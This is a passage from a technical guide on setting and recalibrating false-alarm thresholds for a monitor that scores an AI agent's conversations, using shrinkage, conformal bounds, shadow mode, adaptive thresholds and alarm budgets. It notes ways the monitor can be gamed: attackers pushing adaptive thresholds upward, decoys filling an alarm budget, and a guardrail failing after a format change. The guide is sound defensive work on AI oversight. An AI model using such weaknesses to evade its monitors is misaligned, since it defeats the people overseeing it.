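Here f is the number of flags among the firm's n conversations, and m and v are the mean and variance of the rate across customers. If the rates follow a Beta distribution, the vendor's experience counts as much as K local conversations. K is 0.0475/0.0009 − 1, or about 52, so the combined rate is (6 + 2.6)/(40 + 52) = 9.3%, and the firm should expect about 187 false alarms a day. It can repeat the calculation at higher thresholds until the combined rate drops to 5%. The vendor's figures matter less as the firm's own sample grows, and with 400 local conversations their weight would be only 12%.

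The method depends on how much customers vary. If the standard deviation were 8 points instead of 3, K would be about 6, and the vendor's experience would add little to 40 local conversations. The cyber-misuse probe's uneven results across sources suggest that large differences are realistic. Shrinkage also gives poor estimates for unusual customers. If the firm's real rate is 20%, it will typically see eight flags in 40 conversations, and the formula will estimate a rate of 11.5%.

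Few-shot conformal methods treat each past customer as one example. For each customer, the vendor sets a threshold at the highest of the first 40 benign scores, then uses later traffic to calculate how much higher the threshold needed to be to keep the false-positive rate at 5%. After 19 customers, the largest of these adjustments will be enough for the next customer with 95% probability, by the same argument that gave 1/(n + 1) for scores.

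This method accounts for both an unlucky small sample and the ordinary drift after it, since both affected the past customers too. But the firm has to be exchangeable with those customers, which it isn't if the firm is a bank and the customers are all retailers. The vendor also needs a long record of benign traffic for each past customer, and one unusual customer among the 19 can raise everyone's threshold.

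### Running silently

Even a few days of live traffic can be more useful than any of these techniques. A monitor can score conversations without acting on them, and most suppliers have a setting for this. Google Cloud calls it "inspect only" and recommends starting with it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a similar detect mode, and Microsoft has an annotate mode for some of its filters.

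After one day the firm has 2,000 scores, and staff can check just the highest ones, as in the method of Bashari and colleagues. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, they read down from the highest score until they have found 84 benign conversations, then set the threshold at the 84th benign score. If they also come across one or two attacks, the reading takes a little over four hours at three minutes per conversation.

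The firm has to store every score for this to work. API7 warns that a log of only would-be alarms can mislead, because a threshold set slightly too high leaves the log empty, as it would be if the monitor weren't running. Customers are also unprotected while the monitor runs silently, and a service with 20 conversations a day would need over three months to collect what the firm gets in one.

### Letting the threshold move

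The firm can also adjust its threshold continuously. After each benign conversation, the software raises the threshold by η(1 − α) if the monitor flagged the conversation and lowers it by ηα if not, where α is the target rate and η sets the step size. After T benign conversations, the total movement of the threshold is η times (number of false alarms − αT). Dividing by ηT gives

realized rate − α = (final threshold − starting threshold)/(ηT).

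If scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold can't drift far outside that range, because a threshold above 1 flags nothing and so falls, while one below 0 flags everything and so rises. The error in the flag rate is therefore at most about 1/(ηT). With η = 0.01, that is 5 percentage points after one day's traffic and less than 0.2 points after 30 days. This bound requires neither exchangeability nor calibration examples, so it holds even if customers start behaving differently.

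The false-alarm rate is right only as an average over the whole period, so the monitor could flag nothing for a week and 10% of conversations the next. Someone also has to separate false alarms from real ones. If the software treated every alarm as false, 50 flagged attacks would raise the threshold by almost half the scale, and an attacker could do this on purpose.

Some systems use the probabilities a model outputs to adjust their thresholds from user feedback, so those probabilities have to be accurate. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when to offer a user a hint. The model that ranked situations best had the least accurate probabilities, so the paper recommends choosing a model for its calibration if the threshold will adapt.

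With a fixed alarm budget, the firm doesn't have to choose a threshold. Staff review the 50 highest-scoring conversations each day, whatever the scores are. The false-positive rate can't exceed 2.5%, the workload is predictable, and the firm needs no benign examples. This method suits reviews that can wait until the end of the day. For immediate alarms, the firm can use yesterday's 50th-highest score as today's threshold, but the number of alarms will then vary.

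A budget performs worst during an attack, when the monitor matters most. If 200 conversations were harmful, staff would still read only 50, and an attacker could fill those places with alarming but harmless decoys. The number of alarms also stays constant when traffic changes, so the firm should track the 50th-highest score, which will rise if something unusual is going on.

### When staff read only the alarms

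Once the monitor is running, staff will mostly read the conversations it flags. Adding the ones they clear to the calibration set would push the threshold too high, because flagged conversations have unusually high scores. Suppose the firm starts with the threshold at the second-highest of its 40 scores, and on the first day staff clear 98 false alarms. The enlarged set has 138 examples, so a 5% target puts the threshold at the sixth-highest score. But nearly 100 of the 138 scores come from the top 4.9% of benign traffic. The new threshold therefore flags only about 0.3% of benign conversations, or six a day, and the monitor will also catch fewer attacks.

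The opposite shortcut is to add only the 1,900 or so conversations that passed. The calibration set then has too few high scores, so the next threshold, meant to flag 5% of benign traffic, flags about 9.6%. Repeating the procedure a day later raises this to about 14%.

Reading down from the top avoids both errors because every score from the period stays in the set, whether or not anyone reads the conversation. A deployer can also draw a random sample each day, without looking at the scores, and calibrate only on that. Complaints from blocked customers, which Google Cloud encourages its users to collect, can't replace a random sample because they also come only from flagged traffic.

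Staff can measure the false-alarm rate accurately by reading every alarm and counting the false ones, since almost all the firm's traffic is benign. To learn about misses, they also need to read some conversations the monitor didn't flag.

### From day 1 to day 30

Suppose the firm buys a scoring rule, runs it silently from day 1, and stores every score. The table shows the limits the firm can promise over the month. These limits hold at 95% confidence if the conversations are independent and future traffic resembles the traffic that was scored.

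| When | Benign scores available | Conversations to read | Threshold | Limit on the false-positive rate | Average false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 40 | 40 (already done) | Highest | 7.2% | 49 |
| Day 2 | About 2,000 | About 86 | 84th-highest | 5% | 84 |
| Day 8 | About 14,000 | About 135 | 121st-highest | 1% | 17 |
| Day 30 | About 56,000 | About 100 | 44th-highest | 0.1% | 1.6 |

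The ranks count only benign conversations, but staff also read any attacks they find among them. Stricter limits take longer because the firm has to wait for enough scores to accumulate, but they don't add much reading, since staff read only the top of the list.

The firm shouldn't let the monitor block anyone on day 1. By day 2, it has a better threshold than its 40 examples could give, but that threshold is based on a single day. If that day was a Sunday, or the website was down, the 5% limit applies only to Sundays or outages. The firm can start sending alarms to staff, and wait for a full week of data before relying on the 5% limit.

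By day 8 the scores cover every day of the week. Some customers will have written more than once, which lowers the effective sample size. If the effective size is half the actual count, the threshold for a 1% limit moves up from the 121st-highest benign score to about the 114th. This correction is small, unlike the one for eight customers with five conversations each.

By day 30 the firm has enough scores to set a second, higher threshold with a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, which might be low enough to justify automatic blocking. At that threshold, false alarms would be about as rare as attacks. A low false-alarm rate doesn't mean the threshold catches attacks, so the firm shouldn't switch on blocking until it has tested the monitor on some.

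Each of these limits has its own 5% chance of failing. A firm that wants 95% confidence in all four together can allow each one a 1.25% chance, which raises the thresholds slightly. It should also set the recalibration dates in advance, so that staff don't recalibrate whenever they dislike the number of alarms.

Meanwhile, staff read ten randomly chosen conversations a day, starting on day 2. By day 30 they have read 290. If none is harmful, the firm can be 95% confident that at most 1% of its traffic is harmful, which could mean about 20 harmful conversations a day. So after a month the firm can guarantee a tight limit on the monitor's false alarm rate, but almost nothing about how many harmful conversations it misses.

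### When to recalibrate and what to record

A deployer can easily check the threshold by counting false alarms. A threshold set at the 121st-highest score from one week should produce about 121 false alarms the next week. Chance affects both weeks, so the standard deviation of the difference is about √(121 + 121), or 16. A week with fewer than 90 or more than 150 false alarms is therefore a reason to look for a change in traffic. The normal range is wider if there are many repeat customers.

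The firm shouldn't wait for the count if it knows something has changed. New legitimate tasks can invalidate a threshold immediately, as *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found with a guardrail that compares agents' text. The guardrail's calibrated thresholds flagged none of 192 calibration replies from either of two models. If the test replies had come from the same source, the false-alarm rate would almost certainly have been below 2%. When the researchers changed the request templates and the format of the source material, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's benign replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, the calibrated threshold also cut detection from 11 of 19 harmful cases to one.

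A new version of the agent also calls for recalibration, as shown earlier, and so does a new version of the monitor. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, the threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate differed more than threefold among the six models. If nothing obvious changes, 0DIN recommends repeating the calibration about once a quarter with a fresh sample. The firm can do this with little effort by reading down the latest week's scores from the highest.

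Whoever recalibrates next will need to know what the current number means, so the firm should write down how many benign scores it used, which dates and customers they came from, and whether staff or the software selected them. It should also record the alarm unit, the versions of the agent and the monitor, the rank of the threshold, and the limit with its confidence level. Samaraweera and Shekhar similarly recommend reporting how much results vary between calibrations instead of a single operating point.

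For the day-8 threshold, the entry might read, "The threshold is the 121st-highest benign score out of about 14,000 whole conversations, drawn from all traffic on days 1 to 7. With 95% confidence, it flags at most 1% of benign conversations while traffic resembles that week's." A firm still using its original 40 examples would have to write "at most 7.2%" instead and record how staff picked the 40.
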